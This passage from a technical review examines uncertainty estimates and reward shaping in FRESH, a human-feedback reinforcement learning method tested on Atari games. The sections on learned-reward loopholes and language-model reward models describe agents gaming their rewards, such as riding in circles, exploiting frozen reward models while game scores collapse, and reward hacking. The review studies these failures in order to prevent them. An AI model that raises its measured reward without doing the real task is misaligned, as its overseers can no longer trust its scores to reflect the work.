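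Counting votes still discards information, because a head that narrowly prefers an action counts as much as one that is almost certain. If two actions are equally good, five heads might give them 0.51 and 0.49, and the other five 0.49 and 0.51. The vote is then evenly split, although the heads' predictions are nearly identical. Osband and colleagues saw something similar in their multi-head DQN, whose heads agreed at clearly crucial moments and differed at less important ones. A split vote can therefore mean that the choice hardly matters.

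*Mutual information* separates these cases. It starts with the entropy of the averaged probabilities, a measure of total uncertainty, and subtracts the average entropy of the individual members:

$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} f_j\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} H(f_j)$$

Here *f*ⱼ is the full set of probabilities from member *j*. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this as the standard split, in which the subtracted term estimates aleatoric uncertainty and *I* estimates epistemic uncertainty. In the example just given, the total is 0.693 and *I* is only 0.0002. If five heads gave the two actions probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the other five gave the reverse, the total would be the same but *I* would be 0.64.

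Mutual information has critics. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites proofs that it is not always highest under complete ignorance, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be, and prefers to split the variance of each class's probability. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which uses ensembles to forecast the El Niño climate cycle, adds up these variances over the classes:

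$$V = \sum_a \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(f_j^a - \bar f^a\right)^2$$

This is the closest replacement for the FRESH formula, since it also measures spread around an average, but does so separately for each action's probability. If each head gives all its probability to one action, a nine-to-one vote scores 0.18 and any even split between two actions scores 0.5. *V* equals the amount by which averaging the heads' probabilities lowers their squared error, whatever the correct answer is.

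The choice of measure depends on the threshold's purpose. Mutual information and *V* respond to a lack of labels, but would still accept a screen on which all the heads give 0.51. Total entropy would reject that screen, but would also reject screens on which two actions are equally good and either deserves a bonus. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) treats it as an open empirical question whether disagreement or total entropy identifies errors better.

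### Errors that all the members share

None of the disagreement measures can detect an error that every member makes. Suppose each of ten heads is wrong on 20 per cent of screens. If their errors were independent, all ten would be wrong on about one screen in ten million. That figure would rise to 20 per cent of screens, always with full confidence, if they all made the same errors. Real ensembles fall somewhere in between, and the members' agreement does not show where.

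In the letters experiment by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, for example, the digit networks agreed most on the letter "I", because it looks like a 1. The letter was new to every network, but it resembled the training data in the features they had learned, so nothing made them disagree.

Shared layers make such errors more likely. Like Deep TAMER's encoder, FRESH's convolutional layers could miss the ball in Bowling. All the heads might then agree on one action for two screens that differ only in the ball's position, even if that action is right for only one of them. Fully separate networks could learn different features, but they do not always do so. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that independently trained networks of one common type converged to very similar functions, and kept agreeing on unfamiliar data where their errors grew.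 Making the networks larger may not help either. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes earlier work in which the estimated epistemic uncertainty became small as models grew, even with little training data.

Shared labels can give every network in an ensemble the same error, however separate the networks are. Masks can reveal an isolated mistake, because only some heads learn from the wrong label. But if a person misunderstands the rules of Skiing and consistently approves of passing outside the gates, every head's share of the labels contains that misunderstanding. More labels from the same person would make the heads agree more closely on the wrong answer. Finding the error requires comparing the predictions with something the person's labels did not influence, such as a second person's judgements or the final score.

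## Does using the confidence estimate improve learning?

FRESH uses its confidence estimate to discard low-confidence predictions. Other methods use uncertainty to choose what to ask the person, to encourage exploration, or to lower the reward where uncertainty is high. Few experiments compare any of these uses with ignoring the estimate, and the results on Atari are mixed.

### Discarding doubtful predictions

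Xiao and colleagues tested the number of heads and the thresholds separately in Bowling. As in their test of label types, they reused the labels from the main experiment.

Xiao and colleagues compared feedback models with 1, 5, 10 and 20 heads for each kind of label. Ten heads gave the highest average score and the steadiest results. With one head, the average was below the human benchmark of about 154 points, and scores varied widely. They suggest that too few heads cannot give a good confidence value, and that too many make the network harder to train.

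The threshold test used ten heads throughout and varied how much they could disagree before FRESH discarded a prediction. The limits in the table apply to the standard deviation across heads, which FRESH subtracts from 1 to get its confidence value.

| Limit for actions | Limit for states | Action predictions kept | State predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.02 | about 97% | about 85% |
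| 1.0 | 0.2 | about 97% | about 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | about 85% | about 85% |
| none | none | 100% | 100% |

The limits in the top row, which are also those of the main experiment, gave the highest average score and the least variation.

An ensemble can help in two ways. Averaging corrects isolated mistakes, since the average is usually still right when one head in ten is wrong. Filtering removes predictions on which the heads disagree. The one-head model does neither, and the ten-head model without limits only averages. The gap between these two agents therefore measures the effect of averaging, and the gap between the ten-head agents with and without limits measures the effect of filtering. Xiao and colleagues plot the learning curves but give no final scores for these agents and do not compare the two gaps.

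Averaging probably accounts for more of the gain than the filter does, because the filter removes only 3 per cent of the action predictions, and action labels alone were enough to beat the human benchmark. Part of the ensemble's apparent advantage may also come from using more of the labels. If the program used FRESH's random masks in this run too, the one-head agent learned from only about half the labels, whereas with ten heads almost every label reaches at least one.

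If better confidence estimates improved learning, twenty heads should have done better than ten. By Hahami and colleagues' formula, the typical error in the estimated variance is 47 per cent with ten heads and 32 per cent with twenty. But the same limit is stricter with more heads, because a limit of 0.02 requires them to agree almost unanimously. If ten heads meet it on 85 per cent of screens, and each head departs from the others independently, five heads would meet it on 92 per cent and twenty on only 72 per cent. Ten heads may therefore have done better partly because the limits suited that number.

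The stricter limit for actions is hard to interpret because it depends on how the program numbers the actions. With the numbering assumed earlier, a limit of 0.5 accepts a seven-to-three vote between doing nothing and moving up, but rejects a nine-to-one vote for moving up over releasing the ball.

The clearest evidence for filtering is that a limit of 0.02 for states worked better than 0.2. But the stricter limit also means fewer state bonuses, which can reward an agent for waiting in an approved position. The agent may have improved because it received fewer of these bonuses, whether or not the discarded predictions were wrong. Xiao and colleagues did not try discarding the same share at random, which would have separated the two explanations. They also ran these tests only in Bowling, and they report five training runs for the main experiment but give no number for these tests.

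### Choosing what to ask the person

A person can answer only a few questions, so it seems sensible to ask about the cases where the model is least certain. Christiano and colleagues did this with an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on its own resample of the comparisons. For every pair of clips they wanted to show, the program drew ten candidate pairs. Each model predicted which clip the person would prefer, and the program chose the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the three models give the first clip a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of being preferred, the program chooses that pair over one where all three give 50 per cent. The second pair may be a close call, in which case another answer would add little.

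Christiano and colleagues tested whether choosing pairs by the disagreement between reward models improves learning. For comparison, they trained some agents with randomly chosen pairs, and others with random pairs and a single reward model. The Atari experiments used 5,500 synthetic labels and three runs per game, and the simulated robot experiments used 700 labels and five runs per task. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement made the agent worse. The researchers call the method a crude approximation and would prefer to choose pairs by the expected value of the answer.

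A program gave the answers, so human confusion cannot explain the failures. One likely cause is the small size of the ensemble. With three members, the typical error in the estimated variance is 100 per cent, so the ranking of the pairs is partly noise. Disagreement between the models also does not measure how useful an answer will be. The models may disagree about two clips of strange play, but the answer is of little use if the agent never plays that way again.

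Ibarz and colleagues also found that using this kind of estimate to choose clips was no better than choosing at random, and it slowed the updates to the reward model. They therefore chose all their clips at random. They report no figures for the comparison, but their finding agrees with the earlier result.

The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. When Christiano and colleagues asked all the questions at the beginning of training, agents did poorly, and some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score. This supports the choice in FRESH to keep collecting labels as the agent improves. Continuing to collect labels does not require a confidence estimate.

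In *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting*, Satici and Roberts (2025) let the agent request the true reward for a step only when its confidence is 0.25 or less. Otherwise, a reward model predicts the reward. The method calculates confidence from the entropy of two networks' outputs, without an ensemble. Confidence is low when the agent's estimated action values are close together or when the reward model's prediction is spread over a wide range.

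They tried several versions on three tasks: a grid world with keys and locks, a robot arm pushing a block, and parking a car. The table shows the version they recommend, with the number of true rewards each agent needed to learn the task.

| Task | Rewards, standard algorithm | Rewards, asking when unsure | Median score, standard | Median score, asking when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and locks | 226,000 | 123,000 | 996 | 967 |
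| Block pushing | 961,000 | 216,000 | −9.7 | −9.0 |
| Parking | 431,000 | 101,000 | −5.53 | −5.51 |

These savings are large, but uncertainty may not explain most of them. An overconfident agent could stop requesting true rewards altogether, so this version divides the confidence by 1 + *n*, where *n* is the number of steps since the last true reward. Without this correction, the parking agent used only 27,000 true rewards but scored −9.15. With it, even an agent with the maximum confidence of 1 has to request a true reward every fourth step. In block pushing and parking, the agents needed 22 and 23 per cent of the usual number of rewards, close to the 25 per cent that a fixed schedule of one request every four steps would use.

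Keys and locks is the only task for which Satici and Roberts list scores for a control that ignores uncertainty. The control, which used a steeper form of the correction, needed 180,000 rewards and scored 900. An agent that combined the same correction with the confidence estimate needed 165,000 and scored 977. The estimate helped, but about three quarters of the reduction in rewards needed came from the schedule. Even the smallest number of rewards in the table is far more than a person could supply, so the method better suits tasks where a slow computer simulation calculates the reward.

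### Exploring where the model is unsure

A person can only judge situations that the agent reaches. Some methods therefore pay the agent to go where the reward model is unsure. Liang, Shu and colleagues introduced the best-known of these, RUNE, in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It learns from comparisons between clips and adds the ensemble's disagreement to its average prediction:

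$$r_t = \bar r(s,a) + \beta_t\,\sigma_r(s,a), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

r̄ is the average of the reward models' predictions, σᵣ is their standard deviation, and βₜ is a weight that shrinks during training. If three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3. With a weight of 0.1, the agent receives a bonus of 0.03, for a total reward of 0.53. If all three models had predicted 0.5, it would receive 0.50. With a decay rate ρ of 0.00001, the weight halves about every 69,000 steps. On simulated robot-arm tasks, agents with this bonus needed fewer labels and less practice than agents without it.

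The bonus is useful only while someone is still comparing clips. When the agent visits an unfamiliar situation and the person compares clips from it, the models come to agree and the bonus there disappears. After the last comparison, the remaining disagreement no longer shrinks, so a constant bonus would keep drawing the agent towards situations that nobody will judge.

*UBP2* (2026) deals with this by changing how the agent chooses actions. While labels are coming in, the agent plans ahead using ensembles that predict rewards, future states and long-term values, and it favours plans with uncertain outcomes. When the labels run out, it switches to an ordinary learned policy. For rewards, the method measures only the uncertainty due to too little data, but for future states and values it uses the disagreement between ensemble members, which also includes noise.

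*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) makes the size of the bonus partly random but never lets it fall below zero, so disagreement between the models always attracts the agent. Like all such bonuses, this one can draw the agent to situations that are new to the models but not worth visiting. In Skiing, for example, the models might disagree most about positions among the trees.

*SENIOR* (2025) avoids ensembles and looks for states that people favour but the agent has seldom visited. It estimates how densely the preference data cover a state, and divides this by how densely the agent's recent experience covers it:

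$$g = \frac{\hat f_P}{\hat f_E}$$

A state with densities of 0.3 and 0.1 has a ratio of 3, while one with densities of 0.3 and 0.6 has a ratio of 0.5. The method rescales these ratios to between 0 and 1 and adds them to the learned reward, with a weight that shrinks as RUNE's does. If 3 and 0.5 are the highest and lowest ratios, a state with a ratio of 2 gets a bonus of 0.6 before weighting. States with the skier among trees would get a small bonus, because people rarely prefer clips of those states.

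FRESH has the opposite effect. The agent gets no bonus when the prediction is uncertain, so the bonuses draw it towards situations like those the person has already approved. It relies on DQN's occasional random actions and the game's own points to find anything new. This approach is safer than giving a bonus for disagreement, but it could slow down an agent that needs to discover a better way to play.

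### Lowering the reward where the model is unsure

Most work on lowering uncertain rewards concerns language models. There, a reward model scores whole answers, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores, including answers that the reward model overrates. A *pessimistic* rule lowers the score when the members of an ensemble disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They took the average, the lowest score from any member, or the average minus a multiple of the variance:

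$$r = \bar r - \lambda\,\sigma_r^2$$

Other methods subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead. Suppose ten reward models score two actions. Eight give the first action a score of 1 and two give it −1, while all ten give the second action 0.5.

| Rule | Disputed action | Agreed action |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Average minus the standard deviation | −0.24 | 0.50 |
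| Lowest member | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Only the plain average favours the disputed action. The penalty must be large enough to change the ranking, because with λ at 0.1 the disputed action would still score higher, 0.53 to 0.50. But a λ of 3 is too large, since it gives the disputed action −1.53, which is lower than any of the ten models rated it.

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula:

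$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-r_j/\beta}\right)$$

The smaller β is, the more the lowest scores count. The result approaches the average score when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the result is the average minus σ²/(2β). In language-model training, β is already the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, so Hahami and colleagues propose using the same number for both. If both minus signs in the formula become plus signs, uncertainty raises the reward, as it does in RUNE. The right choice of signs depends on whether the aim is to gather information or to avoid being misled.

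Early results favoured pessimism. Hahami and colleagues report that Coste and colleagues found less *reward hacking* with it, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing better at the task. In *Helping or Herding?* (2024), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion but found that the members of an ensemble can share faults. If every member overrates an answer, even the lowest score is too high. Using the lowest score could also do worse than using the average when the ensemble was small or its members were too alike.

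*RewardUQ* compares the uncertainty estimates themselves, using an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of 8 adapters that adjust every layer of the language model, dropout, and a Bayesian last layer. Each method gives a range for an answer's reward, and a prediction counts as confident if the ranges for two competing answers do not overlap. The ranking score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones.

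The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons. The starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Small heads and Bayesian last layers worked well on a network already trained on about 26 million comparisons, but on a general-purpose language model they did worse than the methods that adjust the whole network. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence.

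In the two models examined most closely, the average gap between predicted and actual preference probabilities was below 0.1 for every method. An average gap of 0.1 could mean that people choose the favoured answer 70 per cent of the time when the model predicts 80 per cent. *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning, so its rankings do not show which methods would train a better agent.

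Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, did train agents, mostly in small grid worlds. A trap offers an attractive false reward of 4, and the real goal is worth 10. The agent ranks actions by a discounted value:

$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{1+\lambda\,U(s,a)}$$

Here μ is the average value that five estimators give the action, and *U* combines the disagreement among those estimators with the disagreement among three simulated annotators. In the final evaluation, an ordinary agent made 16.2 trap visits, and an agent that calculated both kinds of uncertainty without acting on them still made 13.5. Discounting by the annotators' disagreement reduced the number to 9, discounting by the estimators' disagreement to 4, and discounting by both to about 0.

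The grid experiments are weak evidence that using the confidence estimate improves learning in general. Singha programmed one annotator to give erratic ratings at the traps, so uncertainty was high exactly where the reward was false. The reported trap visits also conflict. For a 10 by 10 grid with three traps, one table gives 10 visits for the new agent and 141 for the ordinary agent over the last 100 episodes, while another gives 274 and about 4,290. In the smallest grid, the new agent avoided the trap, but its average true return was −4.0, which suggests that it often failed to reach the goal.

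The formula also fails when values are negative, because dividing a negative number by something larger than 1 brings it closer to zero. Suppose one action is certain to be worth −4 and another has an average value of −10 with λ*U* equal to 3. The second scores −2.5 and is chosen over the first, although it is worse and less certain. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only for positive values. In Skiing, which gives only negative rewards, the rule would favour uncertain actions.

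### From language models to game agents

Some of the language-model results should apply to games. The members of a game agent's ensemble can make the same errors as each other just as easily as those of a language model's ensemble, especially if they are heads that share layers. *RewardUQ* also shows how much small heads depend on the network beneath them. In FRESH, first training the shared layers on unlabelled screens, as Deep TAMER does with its encoder, might therefore improve both the confidence estimates and the predictions.

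Reward models learned from comparisons can also give very different rewards while predicting the same choices, because comparisons don't fix the overall level of the reward. One model may give two clips rewards of 1 and 2 while another gives them 11 and 12, so the standard deviation for each clip is about 7. *RewardUQ* adds a term to its ensembles' loss that keeps rewards centred on zero. Christiano and colleagues normalised each model separately before averaging and measured disagreement about the choice between clips, where a constant difference in reward level cancels out. FRESH does not have this problem because its heads output probabilities.

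Pessimism is harder to transfer. A language model starts with reasonable behaviour, and a penalty keeps it close to that behaviour, so avoiding unfamiliar answers does little harm. A DQN agent starts with random play and can improve only by reaching unfamiliar situations. It also has no such penalty, so the value of β that Hahami and colleagues recommend is not available, and λ has to be chosen by experiment. In Bowling, the heads may disagree most about positions that only a skilled player reaches, and a strong penalty on disagreement could keep the agent playing like a beginner.

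A game also lasts for hundreds or thousands of steps, so small penalties add up, just as small bonuses for waiting do. If the agent can end the game early, it might learn to do so just to escape the penalties. FRESH avoids this because it responds to uncertainty only by withholding a bonus, never by subtracting reward.

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an uncertain reward is a reason to vary behaviour. Their training method samples several actions, scores them under each plausible reward function, and counts only the best score for each function. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and each gives 1 to a different action and 0 to everything else. With two samples, a policy that always picks the same one of these actions has an expected score of 0.5, while one that picks each half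 the time has 0.75. They prove that, for reward functions of this kind, the best policy divides its choices equally among the favoured actions. The method suits a language model that can offer several answers to one question better than a game agent, which can take only one action at a time.

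## Can the added reward teach the wrong behaviour?

Discarding doubtful predictions protects the agent from some of the feedback model's mistakes. But an added reward can mislead the agent even when every prediction is right, because the agent maximises its total reward. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for making progress. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* recounts, the agent rode in circles to collect this reward instead of going to the goal. Circling increases the total reward whenever the reward for riding towards the goal is larger than the penalty for riding away from it.

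### Extra reward that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules this out. The designer gives every state *s* a fixed score, its *potential* Φ(s), which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives the environment reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

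The theorem is that this addition leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses.

The proof adds up the extra reward along a path from *s*₀ to *s*_T, with the usual discounting:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The first step contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel, and the same happens at every later state. Only the terms for the starting state and the latest state remain. If the task never ends, discounting shrinks the latest state's term to zero, provided the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, the designer has to set the final state's potential to zero. Either way, the added rewards total −Φ(s₀), which the agent's choices cannot affect. Every policy's return from *s*₀ changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

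Without the condition on the final state, an agent that ended a game after ten steps in a state with a potential of 5 would keep 0.99¹⁰ × 5, or about 4.5, as a reward for ending it that way.

Suppose an agent can travel round a loop of three positions, A, B and C, with potentials of 1, 2 and 3. The table compares potential-based shaping with a bonus of 0.3 at every step, the most FRESH gives. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

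| Move | Potential-based reward | FRESH bonus, every step approved |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| B to C | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| C to A | −2.01 | 0.30 |
| One lap, discounted | −0.03 | 0.89 |

With the potential, the agent gains almost 2 on the way from A to C and loses slightly more on the way back. Circling forever gives a total of −1, and so does going to C and staying there, because the agent loses 0.03 on every further step at C. With the FRESH bonus, each lap gives the agent a net gain, which it gives up if it leaves the loop for a position without approval.

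Potential-based shaping can help an agent learn even though every policy collects the same extra total. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that an agent with these rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial action values already include the potential. The potential therefore works as a first guess at how good each state is. The agent needs less practice if the guess is good and more if it is bad, because experience must then correct it. The equivalence holds for agents that store their values in a table, but it does not automatically carry over to agents that use a neural network, such as DQN.

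*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other kind of extra reward for moving between states may produce worse policies in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular game, but the theorem cannot guarantee it.

### FRESH's bonus and the cycling problem

Potential-based shaping adds the same total discounted reward however the agent continues from a given screen. The total from FRESH's bonus depends on what the agent does. An agent that takes approved actions on approved screens forever collects a bonus of 0.3/(1 − 0.99) = 30, while one that never does collects nothing.

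Four approved steps in a row earn a total bonus of 1.18, more than the 1 from a single clipped game reward. Ten scoring turns of Bowling add up to at most 10, so if an agent could collect bonuses indefinitely, its best policy would be never to finish the game.

The added reward could teach the wrong behaviour even if every label is correct. Suppose a person approves of moving up when the bowler is too low and moving down when the bowler is too high. If one move carries the bowler past the right height, the agent can keep moving up and down across it and earn the action bonus every time.

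In Skiing, a bonus of 0.3 cannot make stalling worthwhile if the game gives a small negative reward at every step, because clipping turns that reward into −1. But the bonus can still change which route is best. An approved step gives −0.7 instead of −1, so without discounting, 100 approved steps give the same total reward as 70 steps without approval. The person may want this if the longer route passes through the gates, but the bonus would also favour a needlessly slow route that the person happened to like.

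Xiao and colleagues describe a "cycling problem" early in training, when the labels are few and not very diverse, in which the agent gets distracted from the true goal. To counter this, their program subtracts reward to offset the bonus when two successive states differ by less than a set threshold. They report that this worked well, but they give neither the threshold nor the size of the penalty, and they ran no tests without the penalty. The results therefore cannot show how often agents would have got stuck otherwise.

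The penalty is only a partial fix because it detects an agent that barely moves but misses one that alternates between different screens. A higher threshold would catch more loops, but it would also penalise careful positioning, which changes few pixels because the bowler takes up little of the screen.

Xiao and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping would solve the problem, and suggest converting the feedback model's output to that form in future work. This is easy for state labels. Every approved screen can get a potential of 0.1 and every other screen 0. Reaching an approved screen then adds 0.099 to the reward, each further step there subtracts 0.001, and leaving subtracts 0.1, so the agent gains nothing by waiting there or going back and forth.

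### Loopholes in a learned reward

A learned reward can also be wrong in situations that its training data never covered, and an agent that maximises it may find them. Ibarz and colleagues, whose agents learn from demonstrations and clip comparisons without seeing the score, tested this by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not score significantly better in any game than agents trained together with their reward model, even though a finished model should make learning easier. They scored much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically during training while the game score collapsed.

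Imprecise timing seems to be one reason the added reward can teach the wrong behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues found that predicted and true rewards generally agreed better over 1,000 steps than over 25. A model can therefore predict the total reward for a long stretch of play accurately but assign it to the wrong moments. If it also rewards the screens just before a point is scored, an agent may learn to linger on them.

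Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward model. With continuing feedback, an exploit soon shows up in the clips that people compare, and their answers lower its reward. Even then, the score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose. How long an exploit lasts depends partly on how quickly new labels arrive. In their experiments, a program supplied synthetic labels every 100,000 steps, whereas people labelled clips about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps.

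Continuing feedback does not help when the people giving it keep rewarding the wrong behaviour. The annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not subtract points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by letting the ball drop and making an easy hit after the restart. In BeamRider, however, human labels worked better than synthetic ones, probably because the annotators' hints were helpful.

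FRESH protects against such loopholes by having the person keep labelling and by still giving the agent the game's own reward. That reward gives little protection in Skiing, where clipping removes almost all of the penalty for missed gates.

In some of their Bowling tests, Xiao and colleagues trained the feedback model once and then started a new agent, which is close to a frozen-model experiment. The agents with action labels scored well, which is encouraging. But the labels came from earlier FRESH runs and included play by agents that had already improved, so there were probably fewer situations unfamiliar to the model that a new agent could exploit.

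### Using feedback to choose actions

A program can also keep human feedback out of the reward. Knox and Stone extended TAMER so that the agent learns from the environment reward as well, and tested several ways of combining the two. According to Xiao and colleagues, the feedback greatly reduced the amount of practice the agent needed. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, give formulas for two such combinations. One adds the feedback *h*, multiplied by a weight β, to the reward, much as FRESH does. The other, *Q-augmentation*, adds it to the action value:

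$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \beta\,h(s,a)$$

If the program uses Q′ only to choose actions and learns Q from the game's reward alone, the bonus never enters the learned values. Switching off the feedback then immediately returns the program to choosing actions based only on the game's reward.

However, the agent can still behave badly while the feedback is on. If releasing the ball now is worth 1, waiting one step first is worth 0.99. Adding 0.3 to the value of waiting raises it to 1.29, so the agent waits, and at the next step it faces the same choice. Because each delay lowers the value by only about 0.01, even a modest addition can keep the agent waiting forever. If the program also uses Q′ to calculate its learning targets, the additions pass back from step to step and build up, as an added reward does.

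*Policy shaping* applies the feedback directly to the agent's policy. For example, Griffith and colleagues' Advise multiplies the agent's own action probabilities by those from the labels. Suppose experience favours neither waiting nor releasing the ball, and the labels give waiting a probability of 0.9 and releasing 0.1. The agent then releases the ball after about ten steps on average, so a mistaken preference for waiting delays the release but doesn't prevent it.

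Advise leaves the reward unchanged, but the evidence that it finds good policies comes from experiments, not a proof. Unlike a reward, a label approving one position does not raise the value of the moves that lead there, so it cannot guide the agent there from further away.

### Turning advice into a potential

Labels on actions helped FRESH more than labels on states, but a potential that depends only on the state has no place for them. The obvious extension is a potential Φ(s, a) that also depends on the action. The terms along a path still cancel, but the remainder is now −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. The action values that the agent learns become

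$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$$

Suppose releasing the ball is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.99, and the labels give releasing a potential of 0.5 and waiting a potential of 0. Subtracting the potentials gives shaped values of 0.5 for releasing and 0.99 for waiting, so the agent waits even though the labels favour releasing. To avoid this, the agent has to add each action's potential back whenever it compares actions.

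In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to get round this difficulty by training a second value function on any advice a person gives and using it as the potential. They claimed that this preserved the best policies, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2020, both in theory and in experiments, that it can change them. In their tests, the correction that restored the guarantee removed much of the method's benefit. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that later work had adopted the method in the meantime.

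Retraining is a further complication, because a potential based on FRESH's feedback model would change whenever the model did. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a changing potential is safe if each step pairs the right versions:

$$F_k(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

Here Φₖ is the potential in force when the agent leaves *s*, and Φₖ₊₁ is the one in force when it arrives in *s′*.

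A replay buffer can easily mix potentials from before and after retraining. Suppose two screens both have a potential of 0.2, so a step from one to the other earns an added reward of −0.002. Retraining then raises both potentials to 0.5. If the program keeps the stored 0.2 for the first screen but looks up the new value for the second, the same step now earns 0.295, although it is no better than before. Looking up both values in the current model avoids this false reward. But the agent then faces a slightly different learning problem after each retraining, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will keep up with these changes.

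Müller and Kudenko (2026) built a method close to a potential-based FRESH. They learn a potential from the preferences of a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, and recalculate the rewards in the replay buffer after each retraining. They claim that the best policies stay the same, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* could not confirm this because their description leaves it unclear which of the two ways of recalculating they use.

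### Fading the feedback out

Behboudian and colleagues' method, Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), uses advice only to influence the choice of action, and gradually reduces that influence to zero. It does not use potentials. Under the method's conditions, the agent converges to an optimal policy even if the advice was misleading, and good advice can still speed up learning.

The drawback of fading out the feedback is that an agent that has not learned enough by then has only the sparse reward it started with. In Skiing with clipped rewards, fading out the feedback would also remove nearly all of the agent's incentive to pass through the gates.

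FRESH could fade its bonus in the same way by reducing the weights λₐ and λₛ, which Xiao and colleagues kept constant. Once the weights reached zero, the agent would learn from the game's reward alone, although it would still have to unlearn any values the bonus had inflated.

Fading a potential-based reward takes more care. If the program simply multiplies the whole term by a shrinking weight, the agent can reach an approved screen at full weight and earn about 0.1, then leave at half weight and pay back only 0.05. The weight *w* has to go inside the potential:

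$$F_k(s,s') = \gamma\,w_{k+1}\Phi(s') - w_k\Phi(s)$$

The agent then also pays for the fall in weight while it stands on the approved screen, and the profit disappears.

Another option is to adjust the weight of the feedback according to its effect on the true reward, as Hu and colleagues (2020) do for shaping rewards. In their experiments, this method used helpful shaping and ignored harmful shaping. However, it adds a second optimisation problem, and there is no proof that it preserves the best policies. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* found no method that both selects its shaping by measured results and preserves the best policies exactly.

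### Is a changed goal worth accepting?

The theorem concerns the best possible policy, and double DQN without human feedback is far from that in Bowling, where it averages about 70 points out of a possible 300, while FRESH averages 187. The theorem therefore does not show that FRESH's bonus did any harm. An agent that bowls well with a slightly wrong reward is more useful than one that has the correct reward but never learns to bowl well.

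Guaranteeing that the added reward leaves the best policy unchanged can also reduce performance. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents often receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. When researchers corrected this bonus with methods derived from potential-based shaping, the agents did no better than agents without any bonus. Forbes and colleagues (2025) kept the benefit with a different correction, ADOPS, which estimates the value of the game's reward and the value of the bonus separately. It changes the bonus only as much as needed to stop it from favouring actions that are worse for the game's reward. Its guarantee applies only once the agent has settled on a stable policy. Gupta and colleagues (2023) identified settings in which potential-based shaping itself substantially impairs performance, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged.

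A changed goal is easiest to defend when an independent measure can reveal any damage. Xiao and colleagues judge their agents by the game's score, so an agent that only collected bonuses would have done badly in their results. But a score of 187 doesn't show whether the bonus keeps the agent from scoring 250. Xiao and colleagues don't report testing this, which could be done by setting both weights to zero after training and then continuing to train the agent on the game's points alone. If its score rose, the bonus had been holding it back.

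They also did not test deliberately misleading labels, although *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* recommends doing so for any method that claims to tolerate imperfect guidance. In Bowling, the added reward can be 0.3 at every step, while a scoring turn earns 1, so consistently wrong labels could easily outweigh the game's own reward.

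## What happens when human feedback is noisy, late or inconsistent?

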